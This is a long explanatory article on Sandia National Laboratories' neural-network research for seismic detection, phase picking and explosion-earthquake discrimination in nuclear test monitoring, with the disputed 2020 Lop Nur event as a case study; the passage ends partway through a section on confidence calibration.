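# Sandia National Laboratories' machine learning for seismic monitoring of nuclear explosions

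## How seismic monitoring works and what Sandia contributes

Sandia National Laboratories is a US government research and engineering laboratory with main sites in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and Livermore, California. Its researchers work partly on detecting underground nuclear tests. Seismometers, which record ground motion, can pick up the shaking from such a test hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. They also pick up earthquakes and mine blasts, which are far more common. Software first sorts these signals, and human analysts correct the results. Since about 2018, Sandia's researchers have published experiments in which machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples) does or assists with parts of that sorting.

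Most of the experiments use neural networks, which are models with many adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a stretch of recorded ground motion, into an output, such as the label "explosion". Training means running labelled examples through the model and adjusting the numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels.

### From the explosion to the bulletin

A small explosion a few hundred metres underground sends two kinds of wave through the rock. P waves are compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S waves are shear waves, which move the rock from side to side and travel at a little under 60% of the P waves' speed. At a station 700 kilometres away, the first P wave arrives after about a minute and a half, and the first S wave arrives a little over a minute later. Seismologists call each distinct arrival a phase.

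A seismic station's record of an event depends heavily on the distance between them. At local distance, up to one or two hundred kilometres, the waves have crossed only the crust, and even a weak event can leave a clear trace. At regional distance, up to about 2,000 kilometres, waves reach the station by several routes through the crust and the top of the mantle, so the record contains overlapping P and S phases in a pattern that differs from one region to the next. At teleseismic distance, beyond about 2,000 kilometres, the waves have travelled deep into the mantle. Teleseismic records are simpler, but a small explosion seldom produces waves strong enough to show up in them. Monitoring for small tests therefore has to rely on the more complex local and regional records.

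Wind, surf and traffic constantly move the ground, so a seismic signal stands out only if it is strong relative to this background. Seismologists measure this relative strength as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The standard detector, STA/LTA, divides the average signal strength over a short window, perhaps a second, by the average over a much longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches weaker signals but also produces more false detections from traffic and other noise. Sandia has trained neural networks to detect signals, among other tasks.

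The software then identifies the phase of each detection from the direction of the ground motion, its frequency, and the apparent speed and bearing of the wave. In the next step, called association, it looks for detections at different stations that a single event could have caused. It then locates the event by searching for the place, depth and origin time whose predicted arrival times best fit the observed ones. Errors in one step carry into the next, so if the software mislabels an S wave as a P wave, it may put the event in the wrong place or build an event that never happened out of unrelated signals.

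Software produces an automatic bulletin, a list of events with the signals assigned to each. Analysts then delete false events, correct badly timed arrivals and add events that the software missed. It makes little sense to ask what caused an event until this review is done. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in all directions, which favours P waves, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault and tends to produce strong S waves. Depth also helps to tell them apart, since nobody can bury a bomb ten kilometres down. Sandia has also built neural networks to identify the causes of events, usually to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

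### The treaty and the monitoring centres

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose, and sets no minimum size. In 2019 an advisory group of the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, restated the signatories' shared "zero-yield" reading, under which the ban applies however little energy an explosion releases. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that the ban covers any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Plutonium experiments that do not produce such a reaction remain legal, and the United States conducts them.

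The treaty is not yet in force. According to the CTBTO (2026), 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it by February 2026. It needs ratification by all 44 states listed in its second annex, and nine of them had not ratified it. Those nine include the United States and China, which have both signed. In the meantime, the major nuclear powers observe a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing.

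The verification system has been running for years, and the International Monitoring System (IMS) is its sensor network. Of the network's 337 planned facilities, 307 were certified as of February 2026, up from 300 in June 2020 (CTBTO, 2020). Besides seismic stations, the IMS has sensors for sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The radioactivity sensors matter because seismic waves can show that something exploded but not that the explosion was nuclear.

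The International Data Centre (IDC), also in Vienna, processes IMS data and sends member states automatic bulletins within hours, followed later by a version that analysts have reviewed. The IDC does not accuse any state, and as Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, the treaty leaves the final judgement on an event to the member states.

In making that judgement, the United States draws on the US National Data Center (US NDC), which the Air Force runs in Florida. The center processes data from the IMS and from American stations, and reports to the US government. The center's requirements shape much of Sandia's work, and Sandia develops the US NDC's new processing software, the Geophysical Monitoring System.

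### Why small tests are hard to find

The CTBTO says the IMS can now detect explosions down to the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. EarthScope's *Nuclear explosion monitoring gets a new dataset* describes detection anywhere in the world as well established from about one kiloton (1,000 tonnes) upward, and notes that smaller explosions need sensors nearby. Both figures are global, and the network can detect smaller explosions in some places. Where stations have recorded earlier tests at a site, software can search new data for the same wave pattern. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought this could bring detection at known test sites down to a few tons.

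Identifying the source of a signal is harder than detecting it, because the number of events to classify grows quickly as the detection threshold falls. EarthScope describes a catalogue that Rebecca Rodd of Livermore and colleagues built from two weeks of recordings in and around the Nevada test site. The period included one buried 10-ton chemical explosion, set off deliberately in June 2019. An analyst manually reviewed data from 29 seismic and sound sensors and found 485 events: 295 earthquakes, 104 probable earthquakes, 25 explosions, 54 events that appeared only as sound in the air, and 7 events with other, unknown sources. The analyst labelled an event an explosion if it had several explosion-like features, lay at a known blasting location and took place in the daytime. A state hiding a test could avoid meeting these criteria by testing away from known blasting locations or at night.

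It could also weaken the signal by setting off the device inside a large underground chamber, which is called "decoupling". In an ordinary, "coupled" test, the device sits in close contact with the rock, so much of the shock passes straight into the ground. In a chamber, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the pressure on the rock is much lower and far less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. Liang cites figures from a 2012 report by the US National Academies. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made a nuclear explosion look 70 times smaller than it was. The report's estimate for hard rock was a factor of 20 to 40, at which a 500-ton test would look like one of 13 to 25 tons, well under the general threshold of the IMS.

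### The Lop Nur event of 22 June 2020

A weak seismic signal may do little to settle whether a country has carried out a nuclear test, as a dispute that began in 2026 shows. On 6 February, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, DiNanno (2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*), told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. He also said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

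Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, described the seismic evidence. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles (720 kilometres) away. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, and declined to say whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

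On 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that the IMS had detected no event on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, it reported two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. It said they were too far below the 500-tonne level for anyone to assess their cause from these data alone. Osugi finds it unclear why the second statement came so late. The two statements are compatible if read strictly, but the first gave no indication that the network had recorded anything.

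China denied the charge. In *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Ambassador Li Song said the CTBTO's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless. Li also argued that Washington wanted a pretext for resuming its own tests. But the CTBTO's finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence either way, because a network with a general threshold of 500 tonnes may well miss or fail to identify a decoupled test of a few hundred tonnes.

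The most useful independent analysis came from NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests. It found strong P waves relative to the S waves, which fits an explosion. Osugi gives NORSAR's estimate of the size as 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. If the source was a decoupled explosion in rock, the National Academies' factors would raise that to between 60 and 600 tonnes, which covers the yields DiNanno mentioned. But with data from only one good station, a small earthquake can look like an explosion, and NORSAR could not determine the location precisely. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

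Other kinds of evidence have not helped much. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found no sign of a test on that day and called the public imagery and seismology inconclusive. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material. The treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force.

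In this case, one station recorded the signal, but specialists could not agree on what it meant. Better detection software might have found traces at other stations, but it would not have resolved the disagreement by itself.

### The Nevada experiment of 30 September 2026

Recordings of decoupled explosions are scarce, which is a problem for simulations and a worse one for neural networks, since they learn from examples. To collect more, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, set off conventional explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site on 30 September 2026. NNSA (2026) said that its particular aim was to improve detection of decoupled explosions, and that the data would be used to check scientific models and refine detection algorithms. The instruments included seismometers,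 accelerometers, electromagnetic sensors and samplers for tracer gases.

Sandia probably took part, but the announcement doesn't mention any laboratory. The blast closely matches one in the Physics Experiment 1 (PE1) series. *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) described the plan for the series two years earlier. It included three explosions in P Tunnel, each using 13.6 tonnes of the same explosive in a different setting. The first, on 18 October 2023, had sand packed around the charge so that it was fully coupled. The second, due in 2026, was to be fully decoupled, in a half-dome chamber 11 metres in radius. The third, due in 2027, would be partly decoupled, in a chamber of 3.8 metres. Because the charge is the same each time, differences between the recordings should come mainly from the chamber and the surrounding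 rock.

Dozens of Sandia staff co-authored the 2024 paper. Sandia also prepared the geological study of the site for the first shot in the series, *LYNM PE1 Pre-Experiment A Site Characterization Report*, by Bodmer, Townsend and colleagues. It published *Measurement of Close-in Ground Motion from an Underground Chemical Explosion* (2025), by Robey, Wright and Cochrane with the PE1 team.

The first shot's charge was near the top of NORSAR's range for the 2020 event. Seismometers detected it out to at least 300 kilometres, less than half the distance from Lop Nur to the station in Kazakhstan. Myers and colleagues plan to release each experiment's data two years after the experiment. If the September blast was the second shot, outside researchers can expect its recordings in late 2028. Even with many sensors around it, a single explosion provides a very small training set, and researchers will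 first use the data to test existing methods.

### Who pays and who takes part

NNSA's Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Research and Development office (NA-22) funds both Sandia's machine-learning work and PE1. Sandia's *Advanced Machine Learning for Seismic Monitoring* describes the laboratory as one of several in a project to detect and characterise low-yield underground nuclear explosions. Sandia's stated aim in the project is to narrow the gap between automatic systems and human analysts, with predictions that are credible as well as accurate.

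Sandia's main partners are the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories and the Nevada test site. *Explosive evidence* (Arena, 2025) lists the same group for PE1. The University of Utah and the contractor ENSCO also take part in the machine-learning studies. The university runs a regional seismic network in a state with both earthquakes and busy mines.

Sandia's monitoring research extends beyond neural networks. Sandia's *Global Security* reports two tests in which a large centrifuge reproduced, at small scale, nearly the same yield and depth conditions as a field explosion, at much lower cost. Sandia also uses Bayesian statistics, which assign probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity, to locate events and to decide where new sensors would be most informative. Tommie Catanach of Sandia presented the work on sensor placement at the Seismological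 Society of America's *Advancements in Forensic Seismology and Explosion Monitoring* (2025) session.

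## Detecting signals and identifying seismic phases

Before software at a monitoring centre can build events, it must detect the signals in each station's record, mark when each signal begins, and identify its phase. STA/LTA detects signals fairly well and marks their start times roughly, but it does not identify phases.

### How STA/LTA works

Suppose the ground at a station has moved by 10 units on average over the past minute. A P wave arrives, and the average over the latest second rises to 45. The ratio is 4.5, so with a threshold of 4 the software registers a detection. A weaker P wave that raises the short-term average only to 25 would not be detected. A threshold of 2 would catch it, but would also register any passing truck that shakes the ground as much.

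S waves are harder to detect because they arrive while the ground is still moving from the P wave. If that motion has raised the long-term average to 30 units, an S wave has to reach 120 to cross the same threshold of 4.

The IDC's standard detector works on this principle, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), a study of seismic activity on the day of the alleged Chinese test. Filtering the record first helps because it usually weakens the noise more than the signal. Arrays, which are groups of sensors a few kilometres across, also help. Software can add up their recordings with small time shifts so that a wave from one direction lines up. The gain grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 of them can detect a signal a quarter as strong as one sensor could. Other stations have a single three-component seismometer, which records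 vertical, north-south and east-west motion.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's performance. Most of the record is noise, so a detector that never registered anything would be right nearly all the time. Researchers instead use precision, the share of detections that are real signals, and recall, the share of real signals that the detector finds. Lowering the detection threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

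F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it stays close to the lower of them. A detector with a precision of .9 and a recall of .1 has an F1 of .18, compared with a plain average of .5. F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit a monitoring centre, because a missed signal could mean a missed test, while a false alarm takes up analysts' time.

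### Naming phases at Makanchi

Sandia started with phase identification. In *Seismic Phase Identification with Speech Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Draelos, Heck and colleagues treated phases somewhat like the sounds in a spoken word. They used seven months of signals in which IDC analysts had already identified the phases. The signals came from the Makanchi array in Kazakhstan, an IMS station that picks up events from all over the world.

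For each signal, the team took 15 seconds of the record, starting 5 seconds before the arrival, and computed the strength of each frequency over time. A recurrent neural network, which processes its input in time order and carries information forward, turned this into a short set of numbers. Further layers combined those numbers with four measurements: the signal's amplitude, its SNR, the time since the previous detection, and its horizontal slowness. Horizontal slowness, the time a wave takes to sweep a given distance along the surface, is low for waves that come up steeply from deep in the Earth and high for S waves that have travelled through the crust.

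The main test was to separate first-arriving P waves from other phases. Draelos and colleagues compared their network with a simple slowness cut-off and with the phase names the existing automatic system had assigned. The test set held 1,422 first P waves and 467 other phases.

| Method | Overall accuracy | First P waves recognised (of 1,422) | Other phases mistaken for first P (of 467) |
|---|---|---|---|
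| Sandia's network | 97.0% | 1,393 | 27 |
| Slowness alone | 83.7% | 1,392 | 278 |
| Existing automatic names | 65.7% | 1,128 | 353 |

The last column matters most for false events. Sandia's association program, PEDAL, searches a three-dimensional grid of the Earth for a point that would explain the detections at several stations. It treats every detection as a first P wave, but an earthquake also sends out waves that bounce off the Earth's core and reach the same stations later. PEDAL may find a different place and a later time that fit these echoes well enough, and add a second event that never happened. Slowness alone cannot remove many of the echoes, because they arrive steeply, as first P waves can.

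About 75% of the test signals were first P waves, so a program that labelled every signal a first P wave would have been 75% accurate, well above the existing system. The researchers also took the direction of each event from the finished bulletin and combined the array's sensors to favour that direction. A working system would have to try many directions and keep the strongest result. All the signals came from events that analysts had confirmed, so the test did not show whether Sandia's network could reject noise.

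The IDC already used neural networks to identify phases at three-component stations, and *Tuning and extending artificial neural networks used in automatic phase identification* (Hofman, Tomuta and Le Bras, 2018) described work to improve them. Draelos and colleagues left open whether each station would need its own network. They also thought that distinguishing all 30 phases in their data would require a model of the order in which phases arrive.

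### PhaseNet

Sandia's later detection tests mostly use PhaseNet, a neural network that does all three jobs at once. In *PhaseNet*, Zhu and Beroza (2018) at Stanford adapted it from a network design for marking regions in medical images. Its input is a three-component record, typically 30 seconds long with 100 samples a second. Four stages shorten the record, so each number in the middle of the network summarises a wide stretch of it. Four more stages expand the result back to full length, and shortcuts between the two halves preserve the fine detail needed for timing.

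For every sample, the network produces three scores, one each for P, S and noise. It converts them to probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the three results. The output for one sample, a hundredth of a second, might be .85 for P, .05 for S and .10 for noise. Where the P or S probability peaks above .5, the software records a pick at the time of the peak. The threshold therefore determines whether there is a pick but hardly affects its timing, whereas with STA/LTA a high threshold makes the marked time late.

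Zhu and Beroza trained PhaseNet on 623,054 recordings of earthquakes in northern California. Analysts' marked times vary a little, so the researchers trained it to match a narrow bell curve around each time instead of a single instant. On 78,592 other recordings, PhaseNet reached an F1 of .896 for P waves and .801 for S waves, compared with .558 and .165 for an older automatic picker. A pick counted as correct only if it was within a tenth of a second of the analyst's time.

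All of those recordings contained an earthquake with both a P and an S wave, whereas most 30-second stretches of data from a monitoring station contain neither.

### Retraining PhaseNet for the IMS

Sandia first tried the California model unchanged. In 2021, Garcia, Heck and colleagues compared it with STA/LTA on IMS data in *Evaluation of the PhaseNet Model Applied to the IMS Seismic Network*, using an analyst-built bulletin as the reference. They concluded only that PhaseNet had "the potential of outperforming traditional processing methods" and recommended training a new model on IMS data.

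The team had such a model by 2022. Its training set contained 700,681 recordings from three-component IMS stations, with all phase names reduced to P or S. To run it on continuous data, the researchers moved a 30-second window forward 10 seconds at a time and kept the highest probability wherever windows overlapped. The model responded well to real signals, but it also produced false peaks where there were none. Some of these reached about 0.6, while some real arrivals scored only about 0.5, so no threshold could separate them. Keeping the highest of three overlapping results probably made this worse, since each stretch of noise had three chances to produce a peak.

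Heck, Garcia and Tibi (2023) reduced false detections by training on more noise. In *International Monitoring System 3-component seismic signal detection*, they took 14 years of signals from the Late Event Bulletin (LEB), the IDC's most complete analyst-reviewed list of events. They added windows in which the LEB had no signal, and built five training sets with different proportions of noise. At the lowest detection thresholds, adding noise raised precision from .15 to .4 but cut recall from .6 to .5. For every 1,000 real signals, the detector would find 500 instead of 600 and make 750 false detections instead of 3,400.

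Heck and colleagues' best model, trained on IMS data, reached an F1 of .49. The best of eight PhaseNet models that other groups had trained on non-IMS data reached .24. The non-IMS models found about as many real signals as Sandia's but produced roughly ten times as many false detections. Training on IMS data therefore helped mainly by reducing false detections from the stations' ordinary noise. This could mean that the approach takes a lot of work to maintain, and Heck and colleagues assumed that monitoring organisations would have to retrain their models often.

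### The comparison with the IDC's automatic list

In the January 2024 report *Seismic Signal Detection on International Monitoring System 3-Component Stations using PhaseNet*, Heck, Garcia and Tibi compared PhaseNet with the IDC's own software. For the IDC software, they used the detections behind Selected Event List 3 (SEL3), the last of the three automatic bulletins that the IDC issues before analysts review the data. They scored both methods on 30-second and 100-second windows.

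On the 30-second windows, SEL3 had a precision of .31 and a recall of .47. The best-performing PhaseNet model, which used filtered data, had a precision of .32 and a recall of .60. At these rates, given 1,000 real signals, SEL3 would detect 470 and add about 1,050 false detections, while the PhaseNet model would detect 600 and add about 1,275. The model would therefore detect 130 more real signals and add about 225 more false detections. More than a third of these extra detections would be real, which is slightly better than SEL3's overall precision.

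On the 100-second windows, the model again did better than SEL3, with a precision of .19 against .15 and a recall of .59 against .48. SEL3's precision was half what it had been on the short windows, although its list of detections was the same. Longer windows presumably include more detections that match nothing in the reference bulletin. Precision therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the scoring, so these figures can't fairly be compared with the .49 of 2023. It is sounder to compare the model with SEL3 on windows of the same length.

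More false detections mean more work for the association software and perhaps for analysts. *International Data Centre* (2012), a comparison of two kinds of bulletin, reports that analysts reviewing SEL3 spent at least half their working time on the smallest events, looking for a third station and checking alternative solutions. SEL3 also misses important events. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) examined 24 events from early 2008 with no known earlier seismic activity within 50 kilometres, as might be true of a test at a new site. SEL3 included six of them, and a statistical method that works directly on the waveforms found the same number at the same precision. At a more sensitive setting, this method found six real events that all other systems using IMS data had missed.

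Sandia's PhaseNet models were for three-component stations, so the results leave out the more sensitive arrays. In *Global and Local Scale High-Resolution Seismic Event Catalogs*, Linville, Brogan and colleagues count 30 arrays among the 50 primary seismic stations of the IMS and 7 among the 120 auxiliary ones. Heck and colleagues found that their PhaseNet models detected signals from events at all distances, and they thought one model might work for all the three-component stations.

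### What counts as a false detection

A detection counts as false if it matches nothing in the reference bulletin, so real signals can be counted as false if the bulletin is incomplete. Sandia therefore scored its models against the Unconstrained Global Event Bulletin (UGEB), which covers two weeks in May 2010. According to *The Unconstrained Event Bulletin (UEB) for the IMS Seismic Network* (2017), a single analyst with more than 30 years' experience built it, starting from the LEB and spending over 60 hours on each day of data. The LEB normally requires signals from three stations for an event, but the UGEB accepts events from one station if the analyst was confident that they were real. In the version that Linville and colleagues presented in 2019, the number of events had grown from 1,494 to 11,378.

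A program's measured performance can depend on the bulletin used to score it. Linville and colleagues scored the same set of PEDAL results, and the same set from the IDC's own association program, against different bulletins. Against the LEB, PEDAL missed about 100 fewer events than the IDC program and built about 30 fewer false ones. Against the UGEB, it missed about 250 fewer and built about 350 fewer false ones. Many of the PEDAL events counted as false against the LEB were real events missing from that bulletin.

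Even a very thorough bulletin omits some signals. In another Sandia experiment, described in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Signal Detection*, Forrest (2020) trained a simpler network on two weeks of data from Utah. An expert had listed 8,270 events for that period, compared with fewer than 200 in the regular catalogue. The network was designed to detect Lg, a slow wave made up largely of S waves trapped in the crust. At one station, it found 321 of 466 signals, with 52 false detections. At a second station, which had far fewer training examples, it found 118 of 175, with 2,260 false detections.

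Forrest estimated from a random sample that at least 70% of the "false" windows contained a genuine signal. If that held at the second station, its precision would be about 0.7 instead of 0.05. But Forrest attributed the station's poor result to too little training data, and even experts disagree about the weakest signals. The precision figures for PhaseNet and SEL3 are probably also too low because some genuine signals were counted as false, though nobody has measured by how much.

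Missing events affect training as well as scoring. Heck and colleagues drew their noise windows from times when the LEB had no signal, but the UGEB suggests that many such windows contain small events. To limit this, they removed noise windows with an SNR above 3. They also removed signals with an SNR below 4, so their models had no weak signals to learn from. They expected a lower limit to improve performance on weak signals but also to cause more false alarms.

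### Newer detectors

Sandia does not seem to have published another test of a detector against SEL3 since January 2024. Its more recent work addresses other problems. *Exploring Paired Neural Networks to Identify Similar Waveforms* (Emry, Donohoe and colleagues, 2025) covers matching similar records, and *Using Nonlinear Thresholding of Stockwell Transforms to Denoise Seismic Waveforms* (Tibi, 2025) covers removing noise, which should make signals easier to detect. *Induced Seismicity Event Detection using Multi-station Time-frequency-Based Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how Sandia applied neural-network detection to the tiny earthquakes that injecting carbon dioxide underground can cause.

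Other groups have continued to test PhaseNet and related models. In *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran PhaseNet, as trained on California data, on American recordings of earthquakes roughly 3,300 to 10,500 kilometres away. It detected 4.1% of the P waves that analysts had marked, compared with 34.5% for the same design retrained on distant earthquakes. A version about 120 times larger detected 42.5%, but ran at about an eighth of the speed on a graphics processor and a thirty-seventh on ordinary processors.

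These figures probably understate PhaseNet's performance. Ma and colleagues gave it only one of the three components and filled the other two with zeros, unlike anything in the California training data. They also required a pick within a tenth of a second of the analyst's, which is a strict test for distant waves that often begin gradually. In Sandia's 2023 test, two of the models that other groups had trained on nearby earthquakes did surprisingly well on distant ones. Still, the gain from retraining supports the advice Garcia and colleagues gave in 2021.

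Training on a wide range of distances from the start may work better. Rehem and Arora (2025), in *Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection and Phase Picking*, used about 800,000 two-minute samples, half of them noise. Their best model would score a sample with a signal higher than one without 96% of the time. That is a good result, but a station records far more noise than signal, so even a low error rate on noise can produce many false alarms.

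NORSAR has made the most direct progress on arrays. In *Deep learning models for regional phase detection on seismic stations*, Myklebust and Köhler (2024) modified PhaseNet to handle the longer records of regional events. Over four days, their model outperformed the existing detector at the ARCES array in northern Norway, despite using data from only one of the array's stations. In *Assessing deep learning for seismic array processing pipelines*, Kohler, Dando and colleagues (2025) reported clear improvements over STA/LTA array detectors for regional events in northern Europe.

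In July 2026 Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, summarised the group's latest study, which used 30 years of array recordings. Detection was most accurate when the researchers first combined the sensors' signals by the classic method and then trained the network on the result. Letting the network combine the raw signals was a little less accurate but took the least computing, and the researchers recommend it for real-time monitoring. In regions not covered by the training data, the model still detected P waves well but had trouble with S waves. This is a weakness for test monitoring because telling explosions from earthquakes depends partly on S waves. The researchers expect global training data to help.

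## Telling explosions from earthquakes and explaining the answer

Once analysts have a reliable list of events, they need to know what caused each one. A model that labels the causes should be accurate, and its decision confidence, the score it attaches to each label, should be lower when the label is wrong. Ideally, analysts could also see what in the record led to the label. A model can have one of these qualities without the others. Mines, for example, mostly blast in working hours, when traffic shakes the ground more. A network could therefore identify mine blasts accurately and confidently by recognising daytime noise, but it would then miss a nuclear test at night.

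### Amplitude ratios

Explosions produce S waves as well as P waves because real rock is cracked and layered, but their S waves are usually weaker relative to their P waves than an earthquake's are. Seismologists therefore divide the P wave's amplitude by the S wave's, and a high ratio suggests an explosion.

*Classification of Local Seismic Events in the Utah Region*, a 2018 poster by Linville, Tibi and colleagues, describes Sandia's version of the method. They used stations 25 to 150 kilometres from the event, where the P and S waves are far enough apart to measure separately. They calculated P-to-S ratios at several frequencies and corrected them for how much the waves weaken as they travel. They also used a ratio that compares the S wave with Rg, a wave that travels along the surface and is strongest for shallow events.

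A statistical rule combined four P-to-S ratios with the Rg ratio. For each type of event, it used known examples to calculate the average of each ratio and how the five ratios varied together. It then assigned a new event to the type whose averages were closest, measuring distance relative to that type's spread.

A ratio from a single station is often misleading. Kong, Walter and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination*, examined recordings made within 250 kilometres of chemical explosions and earthquakes. A dividing line of 1 misclassified about 35% of the explosion records and 10% of the earthquake records. One reason is that earthquakes send out P and S waves with different strengths in different directions, so some stations may receive strong P waves and weak S waves. Averaging over many stations helps, but a small event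 may have only one good station, as at Lop Nur in 2020.

The method also needs clear signals. *Classification of Local Seismic Events in the Utah Region* (2019), the journal article that followed the poster, compared the method with a neural network on 7,377 mostly tiny events from two weeks in January 2011. Only 370 had signals clear enough for the ratios, which classified about 80% to 90% of them correctly. The network correctly classified 91% to 98% of those 370 events and 94% to 100% of all 7,377, depending on the type of event.

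In the 2018 version of the comparison, the network did better than the ratios at separating earthquakes from mining-induced events, which are small tremors in coal-mining areas. It identified 115 of 120 earthquakes and 215 of 219 mining-induced events, while the ratios identified 100 of 124 and 187 of 219. Both methods identified 24 of 27 blasts at the Bingham Canyon copper mine. Since the researchers had sorted the events into types by location, the network may have learned partly to recognise where a signal came from.

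### The 2019 Utah study

*Deep Learning Models Augment Analyst Decisions for Event Discrimination* (Linville, Pankow and Draelos, 2019) used a more ordinary catalogue covering almost five years. It contained 13,313 events that University of Utah analysts had labelled as local earthquakes or quarry blasts. Most events were recorded at several stations, which gave 103,944 records, 46% of them from blasts.

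The researchers turned each record into a spectrogram, a grid showing the strength of each frequency over time. Each grid covered 90 seconds and frequencies from 1 to 20 Hz. They trained two types of network on these grids. One was recurrent, like the network Sandia used to identify phases at Makanchi. The other was convolutional. It passed small filters over the grid to find local patterns and combined them in its later layers. To label an event, the researchers added up the probabilities for each event type from all the event's stations and chose the type with the higher total.

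Both networks agreed with the analysts on about 96% of single records and 98% of events. Accuracy stayed above 98% for earthquakes no more than 2 kilometres deep, so the networks were not relying on depth alone. A convolutional network still labelled 94.4% of events correctly with only about the first nine seconds of signal.

Linville and her co-authors then reviewed the Utah events that the networks and the analysts had labelled differently. At least one network's label differed from the analysts' on 167 events, and both networks' labels differed on 120. Using the waveforms, the locations, the long-term catalogue and the opinions of several analysts, they concluded that 70% of those 120 were mislabelled in the catalogue. Accuracy rose to 99.1% after they corrected or removed the mislabelled events.

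That figure is slightly inflated. The researchers reviewed only the events on which the networks and the analyst disagreed, so their corrections could only raise the score, and they would not have found events where both made the same mistake. Still, the result suggests a modest use for the networks in picking out catalogue entries that an analyst should check again.

The researchers divided the events at random, which also made the test easier because blasts from the same quarries could appear in both the training and test data. They acknowledged that training on earlier events and testing on later ones would be more realistic, and that new mines or blasting methods might require retraining.

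### Which waves the networks used

Linville and colleagues used occlusion, which means blanking part of the input, to find out what a convolutional network's classifications depended on. They took 1,000 spectrograms of each type from stations 50 to 75 kilometres away, set one small block of the spectrogram to zero at a time, and recorded the change in the network's accuracy. A large drop meant the block was important.

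For earthquakes, blanking S waves at 5 to 10 Hz in the sideways motion caused the largest drop. For blasts, earlier waves at lower frequencies in the vertical motion were more important. Blanking parts of the grid with no signal from the event tended to raise the network's confidence, so it was probably not relying on daytime noise.

These results fit the physics, but occlusion shows only where the useful information is. It doesn't show whether the S waves matter for their strength, their timing or their shape. An average over 1,000 records also can't explain the label of one disputed event. If two blocks contain the same information, blanking either one may change little, making both look unimportant. Blanking a block also produces a record unlike any real one, which could itself affect the network's output.

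A model with a sensible explanation may still not work elsewhere. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on chemical explosions and earthquakes from four parts of the western United States. Heatmaps of the important parts of each record showed that the network relied mainly on P and S waves for earthquakes, and on P waves for nearby explosions. On data from regions included in its training, it scored a random explosion record above a random earthquake record 99% of the time, compared with 87% for the P-to-S ratio alone. The network did much worse in a region left out of its training, while the ratio did only slightly worse there.

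A model that used both the waveforms and the ratio did best in new regions. In their 2024 study, Kong and colleagues also used the ratio only during training, as a penalty on labels that contradicted it. This did not consistently improve performance, because the ratio gave the wrong label for about 24% of the records.

### Why the confidence scores were too high

The Utah networks output two probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.95 for an earthquake and 0.05 for a blast. The higher one determines the label, and its distance from 0.5 indicates how confident the decision is. If wrong labels reliably had lower probabilities than correct ones, a monitoring centre could accept the high-probability labels automatically and send the other events to analysts.

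Linville and colleagues concluded that a confidence threshold was unlikely to work for choosing which events to review, because the 2019 networks were too confident. About 92% of the networks' single-station labels had a probability of at least 0.9, and labels that disagreed with the analysts' also tended to have high probabilities. In some of these disagreements, the network was right and the analyst was wrong. But confident mistakes are a common problem with neural networks, and PhaseNet's false detections on IMS noise are another example.

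The usual training method encourages extreme scores. It penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The penalty is about .11 at a probability of .9, .01 at .99 and .001 at .999, so more extreme scores keep reducing the penalty long after the network's labels are right. Linville (2020), in *Expanding the Value of Confidence Estimates from Neural Network Classifiers*, wrote that such training often rewards "unreasonably high decision confidence".

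### The 2020 attempt to make confidence useful

In March 2020, Linville presented *Confidence Baselines for Seismic Event Discrimination*, which tested several ways to make the scores more meaningful. All the tests used an 11-layer convolutional network.

Adversarial training trains the network to correctly label both the training records and altered copies of them. To make a copy, the computer shifts each point in a spectrogram up or down by a fixed amount, choosing the direction that would make the network's answer worse. The altered spectrogram is x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L), where x is the original spectrogram, ε is the size of the shift, and ∇L gives the direction in which the penalty L grows fastest. This training makes it harder for the network to give near-certain scores to records that a small change could push into the other category.

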